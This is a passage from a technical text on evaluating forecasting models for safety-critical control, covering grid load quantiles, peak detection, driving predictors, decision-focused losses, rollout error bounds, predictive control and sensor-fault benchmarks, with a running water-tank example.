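If a shortfall costs nine times as much as a surplus, the operator should schedule for the 90 per cent quantile of demand. That cost ratio is hard to establish. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, estimated it from Californian electricity prices for 2025 and got 0.78, which corresponds to the 44 per cent quantile. On prices alone, operators should forecast slightly below median demand. Hong and Lee reject this because average prices do not include the full cost of a blackout. They multiply the ratio by a reliability premium that the operator chooses openly, and they never go below the median. Reaching the 90 per cent quantile from a ratio of 0.78 would require a premium of about 11.5, so in practice the operator's judgement determines most of the margin.

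Hong and Lee propose comparing predictors with measures that distinguish under-prediction from over-prediction. The under-prediction rate is the share of hours in which demand exceeded the forecast. The reserve requirement is the extra capacity, as a percentage of the forecast, that would have covered demand in 99.5 per cent of hours. The bias is the average of the 24-hour-ahead forecast minus demand. They also report an over-prediction rate, but it adds no information because it is the share of remaining hours.

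They tested these measures on hourly load from California's grid operator between November 2023 and November 2025. In one experiment, they took four neural networks that used weather data and trained each in three ways. The ordinary way minimises squared error. The second uses the pinball loss,

$$\ell_q(y, \hat{y}) = \max\big(q(y - \hat{y}),\ (q - 1)(y - \hat{y})\big)$$

which is lowest on average when $\hat{y}$ is the $q$ quantile. At $q = 0.975$, a forecast that is 1 MW too low costs 39 times as much as one that is 1 MW too high. The third way adds a penalty for forecasts that are too high on average or too often. The table gives the results for two of the networks.

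| Network and training | Average absolute error | Hours with too low a forecast | Reserve requirement | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer, squared error | 9.34% | 50.6% | 28.70% | +109 MW |
| iTransformer, pinball loss | 10.08% | 21.2% | 13.83% | +1,862 MW |
| iTransformer, pinball loss with penalty | 5.04% | 38.4% | 15.18% | +456 MW |
| PowerMamba, squared error | 3.95% | 38.4% | 12.91% | +371 MW |
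| PowerMamba, pinball loss | 4.19% | 34.6% | 13.65% | +480 MW |
| PowerMamba, pinball loss with penalty | 9.01% | 6.2% | 7.42% | +2,027 MW |

With the pinball loss, iTransformer's reserve requirement fell by half, but its forecasts were 1,862 MW too high on average. Hong and Lee call this "fake safety". The operator needs less reserve on top of the forecast only because the forecast already contains a hidden reserve, which the operator pays for every hour, including quiet hours. Similarly, adding 5 cm to every forecast for the tank would prevent some overflows, but lowering the trip level by 5 cm would have exactly the same effect and make the safety margin explicit.

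Some of iTransformer's improvement was real. With the penalty, its reserve requirement stayed at 15.18 per cent while three quarters of its bias disappeared. The network was also easy to improve, since its error after ordinary training was more than twice the 4.15 per cent it reached in the study's main test. The penalty was unreliable. It made PowerMamba's forecasts far too high and left another network's 326 MW too low on average. An engineer who looked only at the reserve requirement would have picked the penalised PowerMamba, which had the lowest requirement in the experiment, at 7.42 per cent, but also the largest bias.

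The average error would have been no better as a guide. Two of the twelve trained models had average errors of 3.84 and 3.86 per cent but reserve requirements of 17.45 and 12.75 per cent. On a forecast of 30,000 MW, the reserve requirements would differ by about 1,400 MW. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives two different errors, 6.85 and 5.37 per cent, for what appears to be the same model without weather data. Even so, nearly all the forecasts for Winter Storm Elliott were too low, which shows why the evaluation should include the direction of the errors.

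### Missed peaks and false alarms

Operators of a local grid often need to know whether a cable will be overloaded. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) presents an error measure for this question and tests it on 200 feeders, the cables that supply a few dozen homes each. Because a fuse tolerates a brief overload but melts under a longer one, the method averages the actual and forecast loads over an hour and checks whether each average passes a threshold. Precision is the share of predicted peaks that occur, and recall is the share of actual peaks that the forecast predicts.

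The best model overall was Chronos-2, a network that its developers had trained on many other time series and that needed no training on the feeders. Its mean absolute error was 3.8 kW over the whole year but 7.3 kW during consumption peaks, so the ordinary average understated the error when it mattered by almost half. The results also depended on which of its outputs the operator used:

| Chronos-2 output compared with the threshold | Precision | Recall | Missed, per 100 real peak intervals | False alarms, per 100 real peak intervals |
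|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 0.79 | 0.72 | 28 | 19 |
| 95% quantile | 0.38 | 0.98 | 2 | 158 |

Switching from the point forecast to the quantile causes about five extra false alarms for each additional peak it catches. The switch is worthwhile if missing a peak is more than about five times as bad as a needless intervention, such as throttling a car charger. Kaas and colleagues suggest the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as a single figure for managers. That score falls from 0.75 to 0.55 with the quantile, so choosing by F1 would favour the point forecast even for an operator who considers a missed peak 20 times worse than a false alarm. Precision and recall should therefore be reported separately until someone has decided how much worse a missed peak is than a false alarm.

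The measure also distinguished two other models, Chronos-Bolt and TabPFN-TS, whose mean absolute errors were nearly equal at 4.11 and 4.14 kW. At the 95 per cent quantile, Chronos-Bolt missed 10 per cent of the consumption peaks and TabPFN-TS missed 2 per cent.

These results are about ordinary peaks rather than dangerous ones. Real overloads were so rare that the researchers set the threshold at 40 per cent of each feeder's highest load, which the average feeder exceeded for nearly four hours a day. The measure does not reflect how far a peak exceeds the threshold. The models also used weather forecasts made only one to three hours ahead to predict load up to four days ahead, so they would probably be less accurate in real use.

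### Forecast accuracy and driving

Traffic researchers can test whether accuracy on recorded data leads to good decisions by connecting different predictors to the same simulated car. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested ten predictors this way, ranging from a rule that assumes constant speed to the neural networks of the time. Two were too slow to drive with. The other eight each ran in 50 scenarios per experiment with each of two planners, RVO and DESPOT. RVO simply avoids the predicted motion of other road users, while DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for their reactions. The driving score combined safety, speed and smoothness.

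The ADE on recorded data had no significant correlation with the driving score. With DESPOT, larger errors tended to go with better driving. The ADE correlated much more closely with the driving score when the researchers calculated it from the forecasts each predictor made while the car was driving. They attribute 77 per cent of the original mismatch with RVO, and 70 per cent with DESPOT, to the effect of the car's own driving on the traffic it has to predict, which they call the dynamics gap.

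The published changes in correlation suggest that the coefficient moved from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from about +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. A coefficient of −1 would mean that smaller errors always go with better driving. With only eight predictors, −0.51 could easily be due to chance. The improved measure also saves little work, because engineers must run the closed-loop simulation to get it, and that simulation already shows how well the car drives.

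Computing time also mattered. When the simulation ran in real time, the constant-speed rule, which takes a millisecond, scored 0.753 with DESPOT, and the HiVT network, which takes 24 milliseconds, scored 0.616. When the researchers slowed the simulation by a factor of 30, the constant-speed rule scored 0.761 and HiVT scored 0.753. An error measure that leaves out computing time would not have captured the main difference between them.

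Two years later, Bouzidi and colleagues asked the same question with newer predictors. They chose 50 scenes, each 15 seconds long, in which the car and another road user were heading for the same point at nearly the same time. A version of the MTR predictor with 86 per cent fewer parameters ranked fifth in accuracy on recorded data. But with the planner that prepares for several futures, it had the highest driving score of the learned predictors, 0.850 compared with 0.818 for the full version. The car collided in one scene with the smaller version and in four with the full version, a difference that may be due to chance.

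Even when given the true future paths of all other road users, the planner that follows only one path per road user collided in 12 per cent of the scenes, compared with 2 per cent for the other planner. Better forecasts could not have prevented those collisions, so an engineer trying to prevent them would have needed to improve the planner rather than the predictor.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether it matters that a forecast jumps from one moment to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the predictors with the least stable forecasts led to much worse driving with the single-path planner, which had to keep changing its plan. Tran and colleagues found only a weak correlation between forecast stability and driving performance for either of their planners. The studies used different planners, and the unstable forecasts in the later study all came from two versions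 of one predictor. Stability is therefore worth measuring, but its importance has to be tested with the planner in question.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for a better open-loop measure. They compared planners, which output the car's own path, so their results apply only indirectly to forecasts of other traffic. They collected published results for 15 systems on NAVSIM, which scores a four-second path against recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive, which tests driving on 220 short routes in a simulator where other road users react. Only eight systems had complete results on both. NAVSIM's main score multiplies the results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort.

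| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded path | −0.36 (p = 0.43) | 7 |
| NAVSIM main score | 0.90 (p = 0.002) | 8 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 | 8 |
| Staying on the road | 0.71 | 8 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | 8 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 | 8 |

Checking a path against safety rules was therefore a much better guide than measuring its distance from a human driver's path. The low figure for avoiding collisions is not evidence that collisions are unimportant, because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, which leaves little to rank them by, and the closed-loop score rewards finishing the route as well as avoiding accidents. An engineer concerned only with collisions would need to compare collision rates.

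SafeDrive had the best collision result but came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which they say the closed-loop test penalises as slow driving, but their data do not fit this explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the systems that beat it in closed-loop driving, and the protocol used to score all eight systems reports slow driving separately. The cause remains unclear, and even repeated runs of the same system can differ by about five points.

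Wang and colleagues also cite work by Waymo, which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together in a regular way as models within one family get larger. The relation does not hold between families. Average error can therefore help developers tune a given predictor even when it is a poor basis for choosing between different ones.

### Training on the cost of decisions

If average error is a poor guide for choosing a predictor, it may also be a poor target for training one. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training on regret, the extra cost of a decision based on the forecast compared with the best decision in hindsight. For a decision $w$ with cost $c\,w$, where $\hat{c}$ is the forecast of $c$ and $w^*(\cdot)$ is the best decision for a given cost, the regret is

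$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat{c}, c) = c\,w^*(\hat{c}) - c\,w^*(c)$$

In the tank, let $w = 1$ mean closing the inlet and $w = 0$ mean leaving it open. Compared with leaving it open, closing costs $c = 10$ if the water would have stayed below the rim and $c = -990$ if it would have overflowed. The regret is 10 for a needless closure, 990 for a missed overflow and zero for a correct decision. A forecast of 80 cm when the level reaches 95 cm has a squared error of 225 and no regret. A forecast of 90 cm when the level would reach 101 cm has a smaller squared error, 121, but a regret of 990.

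Regret is difficult to train on directly. Neural networks learn through small adjustments that reduce the loss, but a small change in the forecast usually leaves the valve decision as it was. As the survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) explains, the gradient of the regret is therefore zero almost everywhere. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with a loss called SPO+, which is never smaller than the regret but changes gradually with the forecast:

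$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat{c}, c) = (2\hat{c} - c)\,\big[w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat{c} - c)\big]$$

The case for this approach is strongest when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because training then favours accuracy where it affects decisions. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, proved that, under certain conditions, minimising SPO+ on enough data leads with high probability to decisions close to the best possible. They also found that SPO+ had advantages over squared error in experiments on investment portfolios and on classification with unequal costs.

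Rare, severe harm can violate those conditions because the usual proof assumes that costs vary symmetrically around their mean. In the tank example, if the predictor outputs an overflow probability $\hat{p}$, then $\hat{c} = 10 - 1000\hat{p}$. SPO+ equals $\max(0,\, 1010 - 2000\hat{p})$ after an overflow and $\max(0,\, 2000\hat{p} - 10)$ otherwise. If the true risk is 5 per cent, the expected loss is lowest at $\hat{p} = 0.5$ per cent. Training would therefore push the forecast below the 1 per cent threshold, and the inlet would stay open at an average cost of 50, when closing it costs 10. Engineers should check that a substitute loss leads to the right decision in a case they can calculate by hand.

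A broader objection is that training on regret ties the predictor to one decision rule. Suppose the cost of closing the inlet rises from 10 to 50. The threshold becomes 5 per cent, and with the original 4 cm errors the trip level moves to 93.4 cm. If the predictor gives calibrated probabilities, the engineer only has to change the threshold. A predictor trained on regret at the old costs only had to keep dangerous forecasts above 90.7 cm, so its forecasts near 93.4 cm may be wrong, and the engineer has to retrain and retest it. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the theoretical reason to prefer probabilities. The true probability minimises the avoidable cost at every ratio of $C$ to $L$. No real predictor outputs the true probability, though, so training on regret can still do better for a rule that will not change.

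Some methods combine prediction accuracy with decision quality. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2023) describes a loss that includes both. Hong and Lee train several quantiles and let the operator choose among them afterwards, which also avoids solving the scheduling problem at every training step. For most safety functions, it's more practical to train for calibrated probabilities and use decision costs to set the threshold and compare predictors, because valves, limits and costs change during the life of a plant.

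## Calculating how an error grows over the horizon and through feedback

The tank's ten-minute forecast may come from running a one-minute model ten times, with each output fed into the next run. Engineers can easily measure the one-minute error because a new reading arrives every minute. But the ten-minute forecast controls the valve, so they also need to know how large the error can become over ten minutes and how it changes once the valve alters the level.

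### The rollout bound

Let $f$ be the true process, so that $y_{k+1} = f(y_k)$, and let $g$ be the one-minute model. The calculation assumes that the model's error in a single step is at most $e$ at every level the tank actually reaches. It also assumes that if the model starts from two different levels, its two outputs differ by at most $L$ times the difference between those levels. This $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant and is unrelated to the loss $L$ in the cost-loss rule.

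Let $E_k = |\hat{y}_k - y_k|$ be the error after $k$ steps. Adding and subtracting $g(y_k)$ splits the next error into two parts:

$$E_{k+1} = |g(\hat{y}_k) - f(y_k)| \le |g(\hat{y}_k) - g(y_k)| + |g(y_k) - f(y_k)| \le L E_k + e$$

The old error is stretched by at most $L$, and the new step adds at most $e$. If the first measurement is exact, $E_1 \le e$, $E_2 \le Le + e$ and $E_3 \le L^2e + Le + e$. In general,

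$$E_k \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = e\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

or $ke$ when $L = 1$. An error $E_0$ in the first measurement adds up to $L^k E_0$. For a one-step error of at most 0.5 cm, the bound gives:

| Stretching factor $L$ | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 cm | 4.4 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 1 | 5.0 cm | 10.0 cm | None |
| 1.05 | 6.3 cm | 16.5 cm | None |
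| 1.2 | 13.0 cm | 93.3 cm | None |

A tank that drains through a hole in the bottom loses water faster when it is fuller, so two different levels move closer together and $L$ is below 1. If a pump removes a fixed amount each minute, the levels stay the same distance apart and $L$ is 1. A real tank would hardly ever have an $L$ of 1.2, but a learned model of it could, for instance if most of the high levels in its training data were still rising.

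*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a result of this form to Asadi and others (2018). In practice, this means long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the learned model shrinks differences.

### Where the bound is loose and where it fails

The bound assumes that every one-step error has the largest possible size and the same sign, and that each step amplifies differences by the largest possible factor. Independent errors partly cancel, so with $L = 1$ and independent one-step errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the ten-minute error has a standard deviation of only $0.5\sqrt{10} \approx 1.6$ cm. Errors with different causes can also offset each other. *A Numerical Investigation of Indirect Adaptive Predictive Control with Structure-Informed Nonlinear Regressors* (2026) notes that a model's error can offset the error from holding its linear approximation fixed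 throughout the forecast.

Shrinking the bound for that reason alone would be risky, because the dangerous errors tend to be persistent. If a model's one-step prediction is 0.5 cm too low every minute, the error reaches the full 5.0 cm after ten minutes when $L = 1$. Before assuming independence, an engineer should check that the one-step errors do not keep the same sign for long.

The bound can also be too small. The tank's ten-minute errors have a standard deviation of 4 cm, and Gaussian errors with that spread exceed 5 cm in about a fifth of forecasts, so $e = 0.5$ cm and $L = 1$ cannot both be right for this tank. The inflow may be changing after the predictor has made its forecast. *A Numerical Investigation* isolated this effect by giving a predictor the exact current dynamics of a simulated process and then abruptly changing those dynamics. The model's error was practically zero, but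 the unannounced change added about 0.25 to the forecast error, in the study's dimensionless units.

Another cause is a value of $L$ that holds only within the range of the training data. Engineers can check $e$ against records, since the derivation uses it only at real levels. But $L$ has to hold between real and predicted levels, and a rollout can reach levels, or combinations of level and inflow, that were not in the training data. If the model's slope is 1 below 90 cm and 1.5 above it, the error in a forecast that goes above 90 cm grows much faster than engineers would expect from the records. Using the stretching factor of the real process instead would not help, because $e$ would then have to hold at the predicted levels.

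Planning can make this worse. A planner that compares many commands and picks the one with the best forecast tends to pick commands whose forecasts are too favourable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation. The value of $e$ measured on ordinary commands may then be too low for the commands the planner chooses. A statistical bound on recorded ten-minute errors needs neither $e$ nor $L$, but it has its own conditions.

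### Direct and composed forecasts

A direct model predicts the level ten minutes ahead in one pass, so it never amplifies its own errors by feeding predictions back in. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a model for planning and reported that it led to better actions than a one-step model. However, rollouts outperformed the direct model in Or's experiment, so the advantage depends on the problem.

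Whether a single-step or multi-step model works better depends partly on what the measurements contain. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) compares the two in linear systems, both when each measurement contains all the information needed to predict the next one and when it does not. Sensor noise alone is enough to make a measurement incomplete in this way. Suppose the tank's level varies around an average and keeps 98 per cent of any deviation from one minute to the next, and that noise makes up 20 per cent of the variance in the readings. The best linear model for predicting one minute ahead from a single reading then predicts a deviation $0.98 \times 0.8$, or about 78 per cent, as large as the measured one, because part of the measured deviation is probably noise.

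A rollout applies that discount ten times, although the predictions it feeds back contain no new noise. For a reading 10 cm above average, it forecasts that the level in ten minutes will be only 0.9 cm above average. The best direct model discounts the noise once and forecasts 6.5 cm above average. The rollout's forecast is far too low even though its one-minute model is the best available and has a stretching factor below 1. A longer history would help, because several readings give a better estimate of the true level than one does. Developers can also train a one-step model to correct its own errors during a rollout.

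If a predictor accepts different horizons, engineers can test whether its forecasts agree with one another. For the tank, they would compare the ten-minute forecast with a four-minute forecast followed by a six-minute forecast that starts from the predicted level. Shikhman (2026), in *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators*, defines the disagreement as

$$\Delta = \lVert G(u, s+t) - G(G(u, s), t) \rVert$$

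where $G(u, t)$ is the forecast from state $u$ over time $t$, and divides it by the size of the direct forecast. The test needs no record of what really happened. If the direct forecast is 92 cm and the composed one is 86 cm, at least one of them is wrong by 3 cm or more. They also lead to different decisions, because the trip level is 90.7 cm.

An exact model passes this test only if the laws of the process do not change with the time of day and the state contains everything that determines the future. If commands affect the outcome, both forecasts must also use the same commands. For robots, Or wrote out this version of the test but could not try it because the direct model had a fixed horizon.

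Shikhman tested the measure on simulated heat flow and on the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid motion, with two kinds of neural network. Across all test runs, its rank correlation with the rollout error was 0.635. That figure pools different equations and networks, and the correlation within a single group could be much weaker, such as 0.158 for one of the networks on the Burgers equation. The measure therefore seems more useful for comparing predictors than for finding the individual forecasts that will go wrong. Training the networks for self-consistency did not reliably reduce their rollout errors.

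Passing the test is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that always forecasts no change in the level produces forecasts that are perfectly consistent with each other but never predicts an overflow.

### Predictors that feed one another

Plants also use predictors in place of failed sensors. If several sensors fail, one predictor may have to use another's output as its input. *A Method to Evaluate the Performance of Predictors in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Horstmann, Wagner and Fröhlich, International Conference on Performance Engineering, 2023) presents a way to check at design time whether the errors will stay bounded when this happens.

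Their method approximates each predictor by its slopes. If predictor $i$ uses inputs with errors $e_j$, its own error is roughly

$$e_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_j}\, e_j + \text{MAE}_i$$

where $\text{MAE}_i$ is its mean absolute error on the training data. To cover the worst case, the method replaces each slope with its largest absolute value, $\lambda$. When predictors form a chain with no way back to the start, the errors stay finite. When a predictor uses its own last output, each step multiplies the error by $z = \lambda$, just as $L$ does in a rollout. When two predictors use each other's outputs, the factor per step is $z = \sqrt{\lambda_1 \lambda_2}$. The paper counts $z \le 1$ as stable. At exactly 1, though, each step still adds a new error and the total grows without limit, so $z$ has to be below 1.

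Horstmann and colleagues tried the method on recordings from a hydraulic test rig. They trained small neural networks to predict each sensor from the three or four signals most closely correlated with it, then replaced measurements with predictions.

| Measurements replaced | Connection | $z$ | Error of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power, as an input for pressure 1 | Chain | – | Hardly changed |
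| Pressure 6 | Uses its own output | 0.36 | Rose, then stayed bounded |
| Pressures 5 and 6 | Use each other's outputs | 0.68 | Rose, then stayed bounded |
| Pressure 2 | Uses its own output | 1.01 | Kept growing |
| Pressure 1 and motor power | Use each other's outputs | 1.02 | Kept growing |

The method was right in all five cases, but five cases from one rig are a small test. Its error estimate is less strict than the rollout bound because $\text{MAE}_i$ is an average, which a single error can exceed. The method can also overestimate errors. A $z$ above 1 does not prove that errors will grow, since the slopes may seldom reach their largest values, and for pressure 2 the estimate was well above the real error.

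The number of steps can matter as much as whether the factor is above or below 1. After 100 steps, the estimated error is 63 times the MAE when $z = 0.99$ and 170 times when $z = 1.01$. Either could be far too large. In their conference slides, Horstmann and colleagues note that even a stable error can exceed what an application tolerates, and they suggest tracking the estimate during operation.

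Suppose the tank's level sensor fails and the software updates the last reading with a model that has $L = 1$ and a one-step error of up to 0.5 cm. The error in this estimated level can grow by up to 0.5 cm every minute. After 19 minutes, it could exceed the 9.3 cm safety margin, even without the forecast's own error.

The method requires smooth functions, so it excludes networks built with ReLU, a very common activation function that has a kink. The rollout bound does cover these networks, because it uses a network's largest slope, which a ReLU network has.

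### Feedback through the process

Once a controller acts on forecasts, the process itself passes errors on, because a wrong command changes the state from which the next forecast starts. Engineers can calculate the effect by linearising the loop, which means replacing each part with its slope at the current operating point. Let $A_t$ be the effect of the present state on the next state, $B_t$ the effect of the command on the next state, and $K_t$ the change in the command when the state changes. A small disturbance $\delta x_0$ then becomes

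$$\delta x_t \approx J_{t-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta x_0, \qquad J_t = A_t + B_t K_t$$

Each $J_t$ is a closed-loop Jacobian, the matrix of slopes for one full trip around the loop. *IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of this product to help trace unsafe behaviour in a neural controller back to the examples that trained it. The method gives a step in a test run more weight the more the loop can amplify a disturbance between the start of the run and that step.

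The predictor is part of $K_t$, so a poor one can destabilise a loop that would otherwise be stable. Suppose a fast control valve, rather than the slow shut-off, holds the tank at 70 cm. Each minute, the controller corrects by 40 per cent of the deviation forecast for ten minutes ahead. If the forecast deviation equals the present one, $J = 1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. If the model multiplies differences by 1.2 at every step, the deviation it forecasts ten steps ahead is 6.2 times the present one, so $J = 1 - 0.4 \times 6.2 = -1.48$, where the minus sign means that the controller overshoots.

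| Minutes after a 5 cm disturbance | Deviation with $J = 0.6$ | Deviation with $J = -1.48$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 cm | −7.4 cm |
| 2 | 1.8 cm | 10.9 cm |
| 4 | 0.6 cm | 23.8 cm |
| 6 | 0.2 cm | 51.9 cm |

By the sixth minute, the unstable loop would have pushed the water over the rim. The linear calculation is no longer accurate for swings this large, because the valve would reach its limits, but it still shows that the swings grow.

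When the Jacobian is constant, the loop is stable if all its eigenvalues have a magnitude below 1. The effect of a disturbance after $t$ steps is then at most $Cc^t$ times its original size, for some $C \ge 1$ and $c < 1$. If $C$ is large, the effect can grow considerably before it fades. For example, if the loop removes 10 per cent of any level error each minute, and an unexpected inflow starts at 1 cm a minute and also fades by 10 per cent a minute, both eigenvalues are 0.9. The level error still rises from zero to 3.9 cm after about ten minutes before it starts to fall. A safety analysis therefore has to check the peak error as well as stability.

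According to Li and colleagues, using the product requires a known or identified model of the process with its slopes, and a controller that has slopes except at kinks such as those of ReLU. The number of steps must also be limited, because the linearisation error builds up in nonlinear systems. Their experiments used 20 steps. They state that the total weight diverges as the loop approaches instability. But they also discount each later step by a factor of 0.99, so for a fixed $C$ the bound on the total approaches $100C$.

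In simulations, their method identified faulty training examples better than a standard method in 18 of 24 comparisons. This is limited evidence for the Jacobian product itself, because each comparison used only three runs and the score combined the product with two other measures.

### Replanning at every step

Many controllers use model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first command, and then makes a new plan from the next measurement. Errors about the distant future often do little harm, because the controller can deal with distant events through later commands, based on better forecasts.

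Lin, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems*, first studied the case of exact forecasts. They proved that the extra cost of looking only $k$ steps ahead, compared with knowing the whole future, shrinks in proportion to $\lambda^k$ for some $\lambda$ below 1. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, extended the result to forecasts with errors. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the controller's command and the best command from the same state with perfect knowledge, and let $\rho_{t,\tau}$ be the error at time $t$ in the forecast for $\tau$ steps ahead. In the simplest case,

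$$d_t \le c_1 \sum_{\tau=0}^{k} \lambda^\tau \rho_{t,\tau} + c_2 \lambda^k$$

with constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, an error about ten steps ahead counts for only about 3 per cent as much as an equal error about the present step. The last term is the price of not looking beyond step $k$.

The conditions depend on what the forecast gets wrong.

| Error in the forecast of | Process | Size of error allowed |
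|---|---|---|
| Outside disturbances, such as inflow | Linear, no limits on states or commands | Any |
| Costs, or the response to commands | Linear, no limits, quadratic costs | Small |
| Costs, dynamics or limits | Nonlinear, with limits | Small, and only near the best trajectory |

All three results also require a sufficiently long horizon and a process that the commands can steer. Errors in the modelled response to commands must be small, because a controller with a bad enough model cannot stabilise the process. This matters for learned dynamics models, because an error in the modelled effect of a valve affects the forecast for the next minute as well as the tenth.

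Other work supports the decay in simple cases. *Multi-Timescale Model Predictive Control for Slow-Fast Systems* (2025) generated random unconstrained linear problems and found that an error's effect on the first command typically fell exponentially with how far ahead the error was. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) varied the horizon from 10 to 100 steps. With exact forecasts, the error in the commands kept falling as the horizon grew, but with moderately wrong disturbance forecasts it levelled off.

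A longer horizon can do harm if forecast errors grow faster than the forecasts' influence fades. If each further step ahead multiplies the forecast error by $L$ and the forecast's influence by $\lambda$, it multiplies the contribution to the command error by $\lambda L$. With $L = 1.2$, $\lambda L$ is 0.84 when $\lambda$ is 0.7, but 1.08 when $\lambda$ is 0.9, so in the second case the most distant forecasts contribute the most error. *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (2020) derives a cut-off for systems with one state and one command. The controller minimises the paper's bound on cost by ignoring forecasts with an error above $(1 - |F|)/(1 + |F|)$, where $F$ determines how quickly a forecast's influence fades. The cut-off is 0.25 when $F$ is 0.6 and only about 0.05 when $F$ is 0.9.

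### When the controller reaches its limits

The decay can disappear when limits restrict the controller. For such systems, the 2022 paper by Lin and colleagues requires the limits in force at any moment to be independent of one another, and the cost to rise in every direction those limits leave open. The planned final state must also lie close to the best trajectory, which the controller generally does not have.

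The paper illustrates this with a stock that behaves much like the tank: its next level is its present level plus the command. When the command has only a lower limit, the influence of distant changes decays exponentially. The second example adds an upper limit and a target that jumps back and forth, so the command is at one of its limits at every step. If the required final level shifts by a small amount, every earlier level in the best plan shifts by the same amount, however far away the end is. The proof covers only small shifts, which must be smaller for longer plans.

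Suppose the tank's drain can lower the level by at most 1 cm a minute, and a storm in ten minutes will raise it by 15 cm even with the drain fully open. If the level is now 95 cm and the rim is at 100 cm, the controller has to open the drain fully at once to reach 85 cm before the storm. If the forecast misses the storm until five minutes before it arrives, the level will be 90 cm when the storm begins, and 5 cm of water will go over the rim even if the controller replans every minute.

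Even where the decay holds, these theorems bound the control cost but do not guarantee that the level stays below the rim. Such a guarantee requires safety constraints with explicit margins for forecast error.

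## Testing the predictor under sensor faults and unfamiliar conditions

The tank's safety margin of 9.3 cm is based on forecast errors that engineers measured while the level sensor was working. If the sensor starts to read 5 cm low and the forecasts fall by the same amount, a forecast of 90.7 cm means the water is heading for about 95.7 cm, and the risk of an overflow is 14 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Engineers can't detect this added risk from errors measured with a working sensor, so they have to give the predictor faulty inputs on purpose and measure the result.

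### Injecting faults into recorded data

Engineers can run a basic test for sensor faults using ordinary records. They take a recorded history and the values that followed it, alter the history as a fault would, and run the predictor on the original and altered histories. They then compare both forecasts with the values that followed. A dirty sensor changes the reading but not the water it measures, so any extra error in the second forecast comes from the injected fault.

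Testers should draw the list of faults from the plant's maintenance logs and hazard analysis. They should test each fault at several severities, because a predictor may tolerate a small fault and fail badly under a slightly larger one.

Engineers should separately report a predictor's error without sensor faults, its error during a fault, and the ratio of the two. The table shows why, using two hypothetical predictors for the tank and a level sensor that reads 5 cm low.

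| Predictor | Clean mean squared error | Effect of the fault on the forecast | Fault-time mean squared error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 cm² | 5 cm lower | 41 cm² | 2.6 |
| B | 36 cm² | 2 cm lower | 40 cm² | 1.1 |

Predictor B has a much better ratio only because it was already inaccurate without the fault. During the fault, the two predictors have about the same error, and on all other days B needs a wider margin. A predictor that did not use its sensor readings and always output the average level would have a perfect ratio of 1. As with clean errors, engineers should also count the forecasts that are too low separately.

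### Eight faults on four datasets

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, present SensorFault-Bench, a public test of how robust forecasts are to sensor faults. In each of its four tasks, the predictor receives 96 hours of history. In two tasks, it forecasts a single quantity for the next 6 hours, either fine-particle pollution at a station in Beijing or the power of one wind turbine. In the other two, it forecasts every input channel for the next 96 hours. One of these uses seven measurements from an electricity transformer, and the other uses 862 road-occupancy sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area.

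The benchmark injects eight faults, one at a time. The last column of the table shows what the strongest setting of each fault would mean for the tank, assuming the level averages 70 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm.

| Class | Fault | Strongest setting | Effect in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | Adds 0.75 standard deviations to the whole history | The sensor reads 7.5 cm high |
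| Value | Attenuation | Shrinks deviations from the average to a quarter | A level of 90 cm reads as 75 cm |
| Value | Noise | Adds random noise of one standard deviation | Readings scatter by about 10 cm |
| Value | Spike | Adds 7.5 standard deviations to one reading | One reading is 75 cm too high |
| Timing | Time stretch | Slows half of the history by a factor of five | The water seems to rise at a fifth of its real speed |
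| Timing | Time compression | Speeds up half of the history tenfold, then repeats the last value | The water seems to rise fast and then stop |
| Availability | Stuck sensor | Freezes a channel for nearly the whole history | The level stays at an old reading |
| Availability | Missing data | Removes half of the history from all channels and fills the gap with the last value | Level, inflow and valve position all freeze |

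Attenuation would be especially dangerous for the tank because it makes a high level look normal. The benchmark's drift and spike only push readings up, which is the safer direction for the tank. When Windmann and colleagues reversed both, the ranking of the predictors hardly changed. A plant's own test should still include drift in the direction that leads to harm.

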